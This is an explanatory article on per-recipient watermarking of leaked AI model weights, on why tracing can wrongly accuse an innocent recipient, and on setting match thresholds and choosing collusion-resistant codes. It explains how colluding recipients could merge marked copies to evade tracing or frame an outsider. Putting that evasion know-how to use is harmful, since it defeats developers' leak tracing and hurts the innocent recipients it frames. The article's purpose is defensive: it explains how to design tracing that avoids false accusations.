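# Wrongful attribution of leaked model weights to innocent recipients

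## How marked copies are traced and how an innocent recipient comes to be accused

Wrongful attribution of leaked model weights occurs when an AI developer traces a leaked copy of its model to a recipient that did not leak it. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's consent. A single graphics processor can be enough. Liu, Shin and Wang (2026) point out in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on one 80 GB graphics processor because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion weights for each token (the word or piece of a word that a language model handles at one step).

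Developers give weights to outsiders, often because a customer wants to keep sensitive data on its own machines. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network earlier that year, was running OpenAI's o3 model. The weights arrived in locked metal briefcases under armed guard, according to an article quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Developers also share weights for research. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case, and by the following month a download link was on the forum 4chan, CyberScoop reported.

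Proving that a leaked model is the developer's own does not show who leaked it if every recipient had the same file. To trace leaks, a developer can give each recipient a slightly different version. Each marked copy carries its own codeword, which is a string of bits or a set of secret prompts and replies, and the developer keeps a codebook listing which codeword belongs to which recipient. These marks differ from the watermarks that some companies put in the text their models write. The watermark that Anthropic announced for Claude in August 2026 works on the choice of words in the output and does not encode who the customer is, according to InfoQ (2026).

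### Whether any developer does this

No developer appears to have said publicly that it marks weights separately for each recipient. The French company Mistral has come closest. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a strong, unexplained language model to the sharing site Hugging Face. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, soon posted that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model. (Quantising rounds the weights to save memory.) His wording is equally consistent with one mark shared by all the early customers and a separate mark for each, and he did not say in that post how Mistral knew where the leak came from.

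Analytics India Magazine claimed that the LLaMA leaker had left in the release a unique identifier that Meta had added to catch leakers. Meta does not seem to have confirmed this, and a download code among the files would be easier to remove than a mark spread through the weights.

Everything known about false accusations therefore comes from research prototypes. Liu and colleagues built one for large language models. *ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a small classifier that detects interference with satellite navigation, and *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image generators. In all three, the researchers simulate the leaks themselves, so they always know whose copy was leaked, unlike a developer investigating a real leak.

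### Issuing a copy and reading its mark

Retraining a large model for every customer would cost far too much, so the prototypes prepare the marks once and combine them when each copy is issued. Liu and colleagues write a codeword as eight digits from 0 to 5, such as 31020501. They train an adapter, a small set of weight changes, for each digit at each position, 48 in all. To issue a copy, the developer adds the eight adapters that match the licensee's codeword to the base weights. The marked model has the same dimensions as the unmarked one and runs at the same speed. In principle the 48 adapters can produce about 1.7 million codewords (6⁸), but only some of them are safe to use if licensees might pool their copies.

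After a leak, the developer must recover the codeword, and the method depends on what it has access to. White-box reading requires the weights themselves. Karim and colleagues, for example, hide their marks in 4,800 scaling factors that the network applies to its internal signals. To read one bit, the tracer multiplies each factor by a stored coefficient, adds up the products, and records a 1 if the sum is positive and a 0 otherwise. Each bit is spread over factors in all twenty marked layers, so a leaker who edits one layer disturbs only part of it. The weights are easy to get if the leaker has posted them publicly. If not, Liu and colleagues suggest a court order or a purchase on the grey market.

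Often the developer only suspects that a commercial service is running its model. It can then try black-box reading, which uses only prompts and replies. In the prototype of Liu and colleagues, the developer starts a prompt with a secret trigger, such as rare punctuation or an invented word, which activates the adapter for one position of the codeword. The adapter changes which of the model's many sub-networks process the prompt, and this measurably shifts the probabilities of the next token. Liu and colleagues report that they named the right licensee in up to 100% of white-box tests and at least 98.8% of black-box ones, but they would still use black-box readings only for preliminary review or to support a white-box result. Each trigger the developer sends is also exposed to the service's operator, who may be the leaker. For this reason *BlackCATT* (2026), a method for tracing leaks among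 parties who train a model together, counts how many triggers the tracer has to expose before it can accuse anyone.

With image generators the developer can sometimes do without triggers. Fei and colleagues train theirs so that every picture it produces carries the codeword.

Each route produces a string of bits that the developer compares with the codebook. Fei and colleagues use the simplest measure, the share of positions at which the recovered string and a recipient's codeword agree, and count a match when that share passes a threshold. They distinguish verification, in which the developer checks only the codeword of a user already under suspicion, from identification, in which there is no suspect and the developer checks every codeword, then attributes the leak to the best match above the threshold. *FedOT*, another scheme for image generators, shortens the search by giving all copies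 the same opening bits. The tracer checks individual codewords only if those bits show that the model is the group's own.

### Three recipients and six bits

Suppose a developer issues marked copies to three firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar. A model turns up on a public site, and the developer reads 011011 from its weights.

| Recipient | Codeword in the codebook | Positions that agree with 011011 |
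|---|---|---|
| Alder | 110100 | 1 of 6 |
| Birch | 011010 | 5 of 6 |
| Cedar | 111000 | 3 of 6 |

The developer has decided beforehand that five agreements make a match. Birch has five, and the stray sixth bit has an easy explanation, since whoever posted the model may have trained it a little further and disturbed the mark. The developer accuses Birch. That accusation consists of four claims:

1. The leaked model carries Birch's codeword, and the resemblance is no accident.
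2. The developer assigned that codeword to Birch.
3. The leaked model derives from the copy that the developer issued to Birch.
4. Birch let that copy out.

The reading is evidence about the first claim, and the codebook is evidence about the second. The developer infers the third from the first two. The weights contain no evidence about the fourth.

The first claim is false if the match is a coincidence. The reading procedure of Karim and colleagues returns a bit for any network of the right shape, marked or not, because each bit depends only on whether a sum is positive. Of the 64 possible six-bit readings, 17 agree with at least one of the three firms' codewords in five or more places, so a model with no connection to any of the firms has a fair chance of implicating one. Codewords in actual prototypes run to hundreds of bits, which makes chance matches rare, though a longer list of recipients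 makes them more common again. Damage to a real mark can also implicate an innocent firm. If Birch's copy leaks and later training flips its first and fifth bits, the developer reads 111000, which is Cedar's codeword.

Colluders can produce that string on purpose or by chance. Alder and Birch compare their copies and find that the marks differ at positions one, three, four and five. They take Alder's version at positions one and five and Birch's at three and four, and the merged model reads 111000. Cedar now agrees in all six places, while Alder and Birch agree in four each and drop below the threshold. They did not need to know Cedar's codeword, since choosing at random between their two versions at each of the four positions would produce it one time in sixteen. The first two claims are true here, because the model carries Cedar's codeword and the codebook lists it under Cedar, but the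 third is false, because the model contains nothing from Cedar's copy. Fei and colleagues warn that the same can happen with image generators, where users who simply average their weights can produce a model whose mark points to someone who took no part. Whether a coalition can do this depends on how the developer chose the codewords, and a better choice would have protected Cedar.

If the weights were stolen, the first three claims still hold but the fourth is false. When an intruder copies the weights from Birch's servers and posts them, the mark is the same as if Birch had posted them itself. Liu and colleagues allow for this in their description of the attacker, who may get the weights by reverse-engineering a product that contains them or through a weak point in the supply chain. Yet elsewhere they describe the result of tracing as the identity of the licensee who leaked the copy. The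 developer has found only the source copy, the issued copy from which the leaked model derives, and not who leaked it. The Mistral leak shows that this distinction matters even without a thief. By Mensch's account, the person responsible was one employee of the customer, and whether the customer "let it out" depends on what it owed Mistral under their agreement.

The remaining source of error is on the developer's side, and it is the hardest for Birch to do anything about. Whoever holds the base weights and the adapters can recreate Birch's copy at any time, and many developers would keep a duplicate. If the duplicate escapes, through a careless employee, a break-in or a deliberate leak, it carries Birch's exact codeword. The third claim is then false, but reading the bits cannot reveal that. Karim and colleagues concede that their own scheme has this problem, since the server keeps the copies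 it issues and a tracer cannot tell whether the server or the recipient leaked one. The second claim is also at risk, because a developer that can edit its codebook after the leak can attach any codeword to any name. To prevent this, Karim and colleagues have the developer commit to the codebook in advance by lodging a cryptographic seal that would no longer match if an entry changed.

The reading is wrong only in the first of these four cases. Liu and colleagues write that a statistical test against the base model "prevents false attribution". That may well be true for unmarked models that happen to resemble marked ones, but the test would not protect Cedar after the merger or Birch after the burglary. The accuracy figures of 98.8% and 100% don't cover those cases either, because they come from tests where the experimenters knew which licensee's copy they were reading.

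### Missed leakers and false accusations

A developer using a tracing scheme can fail to name a recipient who leaked the weights, or can name one who did not.

Failing to identify a leaker mainly harms the developer, which cannot end the right contract or sue the right party and may well send the leaker the next version too. A false accusation harms the recipient, which may lose its licence and reputation and spend heavily on lawyers. *AttnDiff* (2026), which presents a method for testing whether one model derives from another, and *DistDNA* (2026), which presents one for matching a model's text replies to those of known models, both warn of legal harm to the wrongly accused. Neither deals with marked copies, but *DistDNA* notes that the danger is greatest when the true source is missing from the list of candidates, and this applies directly to codebooks. A codebook has no row for a burglar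 or the developer's own staff, so if one of them is to blame, any recipient the developer identifies from it will be the wrong culprit. *DistDNA* calls for corroborating documents or evidence from the weights before anyone acts on a match, and for a way to contest the match.

A false accusation can also harm the developer. If there was a leak, the real leaker remains unidentified and nobody is looking for them any more. Even so, the developer normally sets the threshold, and it is hurt more by missing a leaker than by wronging a customer.

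Published scores do not always separate missed leakers from wrongly accused recipients. *BlackCATT* plots the rate of missed leakers. In the identification task of Fei and colleagues, a false positive means naming any user when the image came from an unmarked model. Attributing an image from one user's copy to another user does not count as a false positive. It only lowers the rate of correct identifications, as does failing to attribute the image to anyone. The figure that matters to an innocent recipient is the share of marked images attributed to the wrong user. A reader has to calculate it by subtracting the rate of correct identifications from the true positive rate, and the result also includes any ties.

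In the example, the developer could require six matching bits instead of five. The share of possible readings that incriminate someone by accident would fall from 17 in 64 to 3 in 64, but Birch's copy, which has one damaged bit, would go untraced. The stricter rule would not protect Cedar from Alder and Birch, because their merged model matched Cedar's codeword in all six places.

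## Setting the match threshold as the number of recipients grows

With three recipients and six bits, a developer can list by hand the readings that would falsely incriminate Alder, Birch or Cedar. A developer with a thousand recipients has to calculate the risk instead. The developer starts with the per-recipient rate, which is the probability of a false match for one given innocent recipient, and uses it to calculate the roster-wide rate, which is the probability of a false match for at least one innocent recipient.

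### From one recipient to the whole roster

Call the per-recipient rate e. One innocent recipient escapes a false match with probability 1 − e. If the developer drew the codewords independently of one another, N innocents all escape with probability (1 − e)^N, so the probability that at least one does not is:

roster-wide rate = 1 − (1 − e)^N

At e = 0.0001 this comes to about 0.1% for 10 recipients, 9.5% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. When the result is small, N × e approximates it well. N × e is also an upper bound even when the comparisons are not independent, so a developer who doubts independence can use it to err on the safe side.

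*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) applies the formula to an image generator. Each user gets a copy that hides its own 48-bit signature in every picture. The paper fixes the roster-wide false-match rate at one in a million and solves for the threshold. If an unmarked picture yields 48 bits that behave like coin flips, all 281 trillion possible strings are equally likely. About 88 million of them, or roughly 3 in 10 million, agree with a given signature in at least 41 places, so a threshold of 41 matching bits is enough for a single user. With 1,000 users, the per-recipient rate has to fall below one in a billion, and the threshold rises to 44.

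The higher threshold makes the developer miss some leakers. With 100,000 users, Fernandez and colleagues still identify the right one for 98% of unaltered pictures, but for only 40% of pictures cropped to half, brightened and compressed. They point out that a user who posts three such pictures gets caught about 80% of the time. A developer with one leaked file of weights can't improve the odds this way, because reading the file again gives the same damaged bits.

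The coin-flip assumption failed at first. The bits their extractor read from unmarked pictures were correlated and heavily biased, so they had to add a correction computed from 10,000 unmarked pictures. Without it, a recipient whose codeword happened to resemble the typical reading of an unmarked picture would have matched far more often than the formula predicts, and would have kept matching in later investigations. The same could happen with weights if unmarked models tend to produce similar readings. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) gives the same roster-wide formula and warns that a detector with high average bit accuracy can still raise an unacceptable number of false alarms.

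### Testing several suspect models

A developer looking for leaks rarely tests only one model. It may scan every new upload to a sharing site, and each upload adds N comparisons. With K suspect models, the probability of at least one false match becomes 1 − (1 − e)^(N × K). At e = 0.0001, a developer that checks 1,000 uploads against ten recipients makes 10,000 comparisons and has a 63% chance of at least one false match, the same as a developer that tests a single model against 10,000 recipients.

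The developer can first choose a tolerable overall risk of making any false match, then divide it by N × K, the number of recipients times the number of models tested. This is called the Bonferroni correction. A developer with 1,000 recipients who expects to test 50 models and accepts one chance in 1,000 of ever making a false match needs a false-match rate of 0.001 / 50,000, or one in 50 million, for each comparison of a model with a recipient. The correction doesn't require the comparisons to be independent, which is useful here because many uploads descend from the same few open models and will tend to give similar readings.

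The developer has to count every comparison, including second attempts at reading the same model with different settings or after trying to repair the mark. Karim and colleagues let their tracer find either that a model carries a recipient's mark or that it carries an inverted version of the mark, which suggests deliberate tampering. They split a false-positive budget of 0.001 per investigation between these two kinds of finding. With ten recipients and one way of reading the mark, that leaves 0.00005 for each recipient on each kind of finding. They add that repeated investigations need their own total budget.

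A lower threshold is justified only if the developer suspected Birch on other grounds before any scan and compares the leaked model with Birch's codeword alone, so that N is 1. A developer who compares the model with 1,000 codewords, notices that Birch's fits best and then reports the result as a single test of Birch understates the risk of a false match by a factor of about a thousand.

### Tolerance for damaged marks

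If a developer required a perfect match, an innocent recipient's 128-bit codeword would match by chance with probability 1 in 2^128, which is negligible for any number of recipients. But a leaker may fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) or round its weights, and reading the marks sometimes produces errors even in unaltered copies. If each bit independently survives with probability 95%, all 128 survive only about 0.14% of the time, so requiring a perfect match would miss nearly every leaker.

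So the developer has to accept some wrong bits, and each one it accepts lets more unrelated strings match. Karim and colleagues calculate that, for one of their marks, allowing no errors admits one 128-bit string and allowing one error admits 129. To keep the false-match rate at 1 in 2^128 while still recognising a genuine mark 95% of the time, they find that the codeword has to grow to 202 bits, with up to 15 errors allowed, if each bit survives with probability 95%. If each bit survives with probability 93%, the codeword has to grow to 233 bits, with up to 23 errors allowed.

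That target is much stricter than a list of recipients requires. If a developer has 10,000 recipients and 1,000 suspect models, and accepts a total false-match probability of 0.001, it needs a false-match rate of one in 10 billion per comparison. It can therefore set a looser threshold that tolerates more mismatches. But it cannot relax the threshold after a leak because a favoured suspect narrowly missed it, since the rate it calculated beforehand would no longer apply.

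### A worked case with prompts and replies

The same trade-off is harsher when the developer can only send prompts to a suspect service, because a marked reply is more likely to occur by chance than a long string of matching bits. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., NeurIPS 2025) describes a scheme of this kind. The secret prompt, called a key, is an ordinary-looking fragment of English. To choose the reply, the developer ranks the tokens that the unmarked model might produce next, sets aside the most likely ones, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next k tokens at random. The developer then trains the model to answer the key with that token.

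Keeping the random choice secret limits false matches. Any model that was not trained on the pair may favor one of the k candidates, but its preference is independent of which one the developer picked, so it gives the marked reply with probability at most 1/k. The experiments used k = 3.

If the developer sends ten keys and requires all ten marked replies, the per-recipient rate is at most (1/3)^10, or about 0.000017. Over 10,000 recipients, each with ten keys of its own, the roster-wide rate is at most about 16%. Nasery and colleagues use a general-purpose inequality that gives a per-recipient bound of 0.00014, about eight times as large, so it is better to add up the exact probabilities.

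Requiring ten matches out of ten is also unrealistic. In an experiment that inserted 1,024 keys and then fine-tuned the model on a standard set of instructions, 77% of the keys still worked. A leaked model fine-tuned the same way would give all ten marked replies only about 7% of the time. If the developer instead sent 20 keys and required 12 matches, it would catch that leaker about 97% of the time, but the chance that a model with no connection to a given recipient reaches 12 would rise to about 1.3%. Over 100 recipients, the chance of at least one such false match is about 73%.

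| Rule | Per-recipient rate (at most) | Roster | Roster-wide rate (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 keys, k = 3 | 0.000017 | 10,000 | 16% |
| 12 of 20 keys, k = 3 | 1.3% | 100 | 73% |
| 60 of 100 keys, k = 3 | 0.00000004 | 10,000 | 0.04% |
| 12 of 20 keys, k = 10 | 0.00000006 | 10,000 | 0.06% |

The last two rows show that the problem has easy solutions. With the same 60% rule, 100 keys distinguish a leaker whose model was fine-tuned from an innocent recipient far better than 20 do, and Nasery and colleagues inserted 24,576 keys into one model without a significant loss of quality. They also found that quality stayed flat for values of k up to 10. If false accusations are the main worry, k = 3 therefore seems to allow more chance matches than necessary, although replies that the unmarked model finds less likely may fade sooner under fine-tuning.

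All these figures are worst-case bounds, and other recipients' copies may match much less often. The marked reply lies outside the top 80% of the unmarked model's probability, so that model gives it less than 20% of the time. The average across all the keys was 1.4%. If Birch's copy leaks and behaves like the unmarked model on Cedar's keys, the 12-of-20 rule has at most about a 0.01% chance of matching it to Cedar. Over 100 recipients, the chance of a false match is then at most about 1% instead of 73%. Relying on the lower figure without measuring it would be rash, because the developer has trained Birch's copy to answer hundreds of prompts with tokens just outside the likely ones. The copy could have learned to do this on other prompts too, and its match rate on Cedar's keys could then climb back towards one in three.

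The paper's false-positive tests do not settle this. Nasery and colleagues compared six marked models with 14 unmarked public ones from different families, and found that even ten keys separated the two groups well. But 14 models are too few to establish a small error rate, since even no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. The tests also compared marked models with unmarked ones, whereas a developer tracing a leak has to tell one marked copy from another.

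Allowing for evasive settings also raises the false match rate. A service can hide some marks by making its replies more random, and one countermeasure in the paper is to train the model to give either of two replies to each key. If both replies come from the same three candidates, an unrelated model can match each key with probability two thirds, and its chance of passing the ten-of-ten rule rises from 0.0017% to about 1.7%.

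### The closest innocent and the highest scorer

As the number of recipients grows, the best-matching innocent recipient tends to score higher, just as the tallest person in a large crowd is likely to be taller than the tallest in a small one. The table shows this for random 48-bit codewords compared with an unmarked model whose bits behave like coin flips. The middle column gives the median score of the best-matching innocent recipient. The last column gives the threshold that keeps the false-match rate across all recipients below one in a million, using the same calculation as Fernandez and colleagues.

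| Recipients | Best-fitting innocent | Threshold needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| 1,000 | 35 of 48 | 44 of 48 |
| 100,000 | 39 of 48 | 46 of 48 |

With 1,000 recipients, then, somebody will typically agree with an unrelated model in 73% of positions. Presented alone, that figure might look like evidence.

Karim and colleagues made the same kind of measurement on real networks. They read the mark from a copy they had issued to one station and recorded the share of positions at which it disagreed with the codeword of the closest innocent station. This share was 0.29 to 0.31 with 40 stations fewer than the largest test, that is, with 10 stations, and 0.25 to 0.26 with 40. A drop is expected with more stations, but they account for only about a quarter of it, by a rough calculation that treats damage to the mark as random flips. The marks also had fewer errors in the experiment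 with 40 stations, where the true owner's disagreement was 0.05 to 0.06 instead of 0.12 to 0.15. Random damage pushes every innocent station's disagreement towards one half, so less damage lowers the closest innocent's disagreement too. The gap between the owner and the closest innocent did not shrink, and nothing in the experiment suggests that 40 recipients were too many.

A developer who names whoever scores highest will accuse someone, barring a tie, even when the suspect model is unrelated or comes from a copy that the codebook does not list. In the example with Alder, Birch and Cedar, 17 of the 64 possible readings lead to an accusation at a threshold of five. Without a threshold, all 64 do except for ties.

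The identification procedure of Nasery and colleagues puts each key into a random subset of the copies, which is meant to withstand coalitions of recipients. Whenever the suspect model gives a marked reply, the developer adds a point to every recipient who holds that key, and at the end picks the recipient with the most points. This works well if the model is one of the copies. With 2,048 keys and about 24% of them in each copy, the source collects about 500 points and a typical innocent recipient about 120. But if the model is unrelated and gives a single marked reply by luck, about a quarter of the recipients tie for first place with one point each, and the procedure still requires the developer to name one of them.

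Fernandez and colleagues apply the threshold before they pick the best match. If no user passes, they conclude that the picture came from none of the copies. They count false accusations, meaning marked pictures attributed to the wrong user, separately from unmarked pictures attributed to anyone. They found no false accusations in 100,000 pictures from 1,000 models. They credit the high threshold, which they had set to keep out unmarked pictures but which also kept out wrong users.

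A developer can also test first whether the model is one of its own, and look for a recipient only if it is. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) applies this approach to text watermarks. When the detector takes the highest score over all users' keys, the bound on false positives rises with the number of keys. The paper therefore reserves some tokens for a common watermark that shows only whether the text is watermarked, and the bound for that part does not depend on the number of keys. The shared opening bits of *FedOT* serve the same purpose for image generators. A first test of this kind protects innocent recipients well against a match with an unrelated model. It protects them much less after a real leak, because every marked copy passes the test and the developer must still compare the remaining bits with those of every recipient.

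### Duplicate codewords

No threshold can separate two recipients who have the same codeword, because a copy leaked by either one matches both equally well. Duplicates can be likely even when there are far more possible codewords than recipients, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of recipients. A developer who draws 32-bit codewords at random for 100,000 recipients creates about 5 billion pairs. There are about 4.3 billion possible codewords, so the expected number of identical pairs is 1.16, and the chance of at least one is about 69%.

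Duplicate marks matter when the developer reads every copy at the same positions, as with the tracing marks of Karim and colleagues. By contrast, *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) uses 32-bit marks to record who contributed to a model as it passes from one developer to the next, and each contributor's private key determines which weights hold the mark. Two contributors with the same 32 bits would still have them in different places.

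The developer can prevent duplicate codewords in a few seconds by comparing each new codeword with those already in the codebook and drawing again if it finds a match. It should also reject near-duplicates, since a little damage can turn one into the other. Among 10,000 random codewords of 128 bits, there is about a 27% chance that some pair differs in 32 positions or fewer. Karim and colleagues prove that the true source's codeword is always the closest match if the damage changes fewer than half as many bits as separate the two closest codewords. With codewords at least 48 bits apart, this covers any 23 damaged bits, even if an attacker chose them. The guarantee applies only to a single leaked copy, because recipients who merge their copies can change far more bits. Tracing merged copies requires codes designed for that purpose.

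### Choosing a length and a threshold

A developer can combine these factors to set the threshold before it issues the first copy. The example below assumes 1,000 recipients, 50 suspect models, an error budget of one in 1,000, and bits that the developer reads from the weights.

1. **Count the comparisons.** N should include everyone who will ever receive a copy under this codebook, former customers among them, because their codewords stay in the list. K should be a generous estimate of the models the developer will test. Here N × K is 50,000.

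2. **Divide the budget.** The per-recipient rate must not exceed 0.001 / 50,000 = 0.00000002. If the developer plans to read each model in two different ways, it should halve this again.

3. **Measure the damage.** The developer marks some test copies, treats them as a leaker might, by fine-tuning, pruning and rounding, and counts the wrong bits. It should plan for a bad case rather than the average. The example assumes that 15% of the bits come out wrong, about what Karim and colleagues saw in the worse of their two experiments with ten stations.

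4. **Find the shortest codeword that meets both demands.** For each length, the developer finds the largest number of wrong bits that keeps chance matches below the rate in step 2, then checks how often a damaged but genuine mark would pass. With 64 bits it can allow 10 errors, and a copy with 15% damage would pass only about 64% of the time. With 128 bits it can allow 33, so the threshold is 95 matching bits, and the same copy would pass more than 99.9% of the time. At 20% damage the figure is still about 96%, but at 25% it falls to about 63%, so the developer should lengthen the codeword if it expects damage on that scale.

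5. **Draw the codewords and check their spacing.** For 1,000 recipients and 128 bits, a minimum distance of 48 is practical. Early draws nearly always pass, and the last few take about half a dozen attempts each.

6. **Test the coin-flip assumption.** The developer reads unmarked models, and also copies it made for other recipients, against every codeword. The scores should centre on 64 matching bits and rarely stray beyond about 45 or 83. No practical experiment can confirm a rate of one in 50 million directly, but a lopsided or unusually wide spread of scores would show that the calculated rate is wrong. The developer must then correct the reading procedure before it relies on the threshold.

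7. **Record the threshold before any leak.** If several recipients pass it, the developer should look at the gap between the best two before singling anyone out, and if nobody passes, it names nobody.

After the fiftieth suspect model, the budget for false matches is used up. The developer can set a new budget and accept the added risk, or raise the threshold for later tests. Raising it from 95 to 97 matching bits out of 128 cuts the probability of a false match roughly ninefold, and the test still catches more than 99% of copies with 15% of their bits damaged.

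## Choosing codes that colluders cannot use to frame an outsider

Suppose a developer issues three marked copies with the codewords 110, 011 and 010. The holders of 110 and 011 compare their copies and find differences only at positions 1 and 3, since both have a 1 at position 2. By choosing either version at each position that differs, they can build a model with the codeword 110, 011, 111 or 010. The last is the third recipient's codeword, so they can frame that recipient just as Alder and Birch could frame Cedar.

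The developer could have avoided this by giving the third recipient 000. The first two recipients both have a 1 at position 2, so they cannot produce that string, and neither of the other pairs can produce the remaining recipient's codeword.

### The marking assumption and frameproof codes

This reasoning assumes that the colluders leave position 2 alone. Their copies agree there, so they cannot see that it holds a mark. *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* (Boneh and Shaw, 1998; first presented in 1995) generalizes this as the marking assumption, under which a coalition can change a codeword only at positions where its members' copies differ. *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* (Peikert, shelat and Smith) allows the members to leave a 0, a 1 or an unreadable mark at those positions.

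When codewords are made of digits, like those of Liu and colleagues, it matters whether colluders who hold a 3 and a 1 at the same position can produce a 2 there. *Randomized Frameproof Codes* (Anthapadmanabhan and Barg, 2008) distinguishes a narrow model, where colluders can use only the symbols they hold at each position, from a wide one, where they can write any symbol at a position where their codewords differ. The two models are the same for bits, because colluders whose codewords differ at a position already hold both a 0 and a 1 there.

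A code is c-frameproof if no coalition of up to c recipients can produce the codeword of anyone outside it. The simplest example from Boneh and Shaw gives each recipient a codeword with a single 1, in a different position for each recipient. Four recipients get 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. To frame the third recipient, a coalition would need a 1 at position 3, but its members all have a 0 there, so they see no difference and cannot change that bit. The argument works for coalitions of any size.

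Giving each recipient its own position requires N positions for N recipients. No shorter binary code is safe against large coalitions. Shangguan, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *New Bounds For Frameproof Codes*, prove that a binary code safe against coalitions of up to w has no more codewords than positions if its length is below w(w + 1)/2. Protecting 1,000 recipients against coalitions of up to 45 therefore takes at least 1,000 positions.

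Boneh and Shaw's second construction can be shorter when coalitions are small. To protect N recipients against up to c colluders, the developer gives each recipient a random sequence of 8c × log₂N symbols from an alphabet of 2c, then writes each symbol as a block of 2c bits with a single 1. The total length is 16c² × log₂N bits. For 1,000 recipients and pairs of colluders, that is about 160 symbols from an alphabet of four, or 640 bits. Any two sequences match in 40 of the 160 positions on average, and the developer chooses a set in which no two match in as many as 80. Two colluders together therefore match any outsider in fewer than 160 positions, so in at least one position the outsider has a symbol that neither colluder has. The outsider's block for that symbol has a 1 where both colluders have a 0, and they cannot produce that 1.

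With coalitions of three, the same formula gives about 1,435 bits, more than the 1,000 of the simple code, so the construction saves bits only when the roster is longer. Boneh and Shaw's construction for pairs adds 64 positions each time the roster doubles. Later codes that Anthapadmanabhan and Barg cite for comparison add only about five, and their own add two if the developer accepts a small probability that some outsider can be framed.

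### Why a frameproof code may catch nobody

The holders of 1000 and 0100 can set both positions where their codewords differ to 0 and leak a model marked 0000, which is nobody's codeword. If the developer accuses only recipients whose codewords match exactly, it won't accuse an outsider, but it can't identify the leakers either, because any other pair could have produced 0000.

A frameproof code would be enough in the setting that Anthapadmanabhan and Barg study. Their software checks its own mark each time it starts and runs only if the mark is a valid codeword, so colluders gain nothing from an invalid mark such as 0000. A model's weights contain no such check and run with any mark. A developer that wants to find leakers therefore needs a code that is traceable as well as frameproof.

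*Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes* (2012) describes two stronger properties that help separate these aims. In a secure frameproof code, two coalitions with no members in common cannot produce the same string. The single-1 code lacks this property, because the first two recipients can produce 0000 and so can the last two. The identifiable parent property is stronger still, requiring every string that a coalition can produce to identify at least one of its members.

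For binary codewords, that last demand is impossible to meet once there are three recipients and two of them may collude. Boneh and Shaw prove this with a majority vote. Given any three codewords, the majority string has, at each position, the bit that at least two of them share. For 100, 010 and 001, it is 000. Any two of the three recipients could have produced this string, because it has their bit wherever their codewords agree, and they could write either bit where they differ. A developer who reads it knows that at least two of the three colluded, or that someone outside the three was involved. But no recipient belongs to all three possible pairs, so anyone the developer names may be innocent.

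Longer codewords don't help. If the three possible pairs of colluders are equally likely and the developer always names someone, it names an innocent recipient at least a third of the time. It can avoid this by naming nobody, so under the theorem some error is unavoidable, but not necessarily a false accusation.

A code can prevent framing if its symbols are digits and the narrow model holds. Six recipients could each get a different digit at a single position, and a merged copy would then have to show a digit that one of the colluders holds. Experiments would have to test whether merging two adapters leaves one of the original digits readable.

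### Accepting a small error

The majority attack works because the colluders know, or can guess, the third codeword, which they need to compute the majority. If the developer chooses the codewords partly at random and keeps them secret, two colluders can produce a misleading string only by chance, and the developer can make that chance as small as it wants. A collusion-secure code with error ε gives this protection against any coalition of up to c recipients. Whatever the coalition's strategy, the developer names a member and no outsider with probability at least 1 − ε.

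Boneh and Shaw's code of this kind resembles a staircase. Four recipients need three blocks of d positions each:

| Recipient | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | all 1 | all 1 | all 1 |
| Second | all 0 | all 1 | all 1 |
| Third | all 0 | all 0 | all 1 |
| Fourth | all 0 | all 0 | all 0 |

The developer then shuffles the positions in the same secret order for everyone. Suppose the second and fourth recipients collude. They see differences at every position in blocks 2 and 3, but because of the shuffle they can't tell which block a position belongs to. Whatever they write at those positions, the two blocks end up with about the same share of 1s, say half.

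The developer, who knows the order, finds no 1s in block 1 and about half 1s in each of blocks 2 and 3. Only the third recipient's codeword differs between blocks 2 and 3, so the similar share of 1s in those blocks clears the third recipient. The increase from block 1 to block 2 incriminates the second recipient, because a coalition without that recipient could not have told those blocks apart. The 0s in block 3 incriminate the fourth recipient, since everyone else has only 1s there.

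Colluders can frame an innocent recipient only if, by chance, they put noticeably more 1s in one block than in the next, and longer blocks make that less likely. As Peikert and colleagues state the result, a block length of 2c² × log(2c/ε) is enough for c + 1 recipients, where ε is the error. With four recipients, an error of 0.001 and natural logarithms, this gives 157 positions per block and 471 in all.

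Lowering the error probability lengthens the code only a little. A developer that expects to test 50 leaked models and wants a total risk of 0.001 needs ε = 0.00002 for each, which takes a code of about 680 positions. The developer does not also need to divide by the number of recipients, because ε already bounds the chance of accusing any outsider.

For 100 recipients, all but one of whom might collude, the staircase code would need about 24 million positions. Boneh and Shaw shorten it for large numbers of recipients by assuming that at most c of them collude, but the length still grows with the fourth power of c. Peikert and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small error probabilities, no code's length can grow more slowly than the square of c. Tardos codes, which use randomised scoring, achieve that rate. If more than c recipients collude, the general guarantee no longer holds, so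 a developer that shortens the code by planning for too small a coalition loses the guaranteed protection for outsiders as well as the assurance of catching a colluder.

The staircase also shows that a traceable code may not be frameproof, even against two colluders. The first recipient's codeword is all 1s and the last recipient's is all 0s. Because their copies differ in every position, under the marking assumption they could produce any string, including the second recipient's codeword. The second recipient is protected because the pair doesn't know the secret order and would have to guess it. *Near optimal constructions of frameproof codes* (2024) notes that a code that identifies a parent with no error is also frameproof. Anthapadmanabhan and Barg point out that this no longer follows once the developer tolerates a small error.

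### Frameproof codes and match thresholds

A frameproof code prevents colluders from producing an outsider's exact codeword, but developers accept imperfect matches because marks get damaged. In the single-1 code, 0000 differs from every recipient's codeword at one position, so a developer that allowed one wrong bit would match 0000 to all four recipients.

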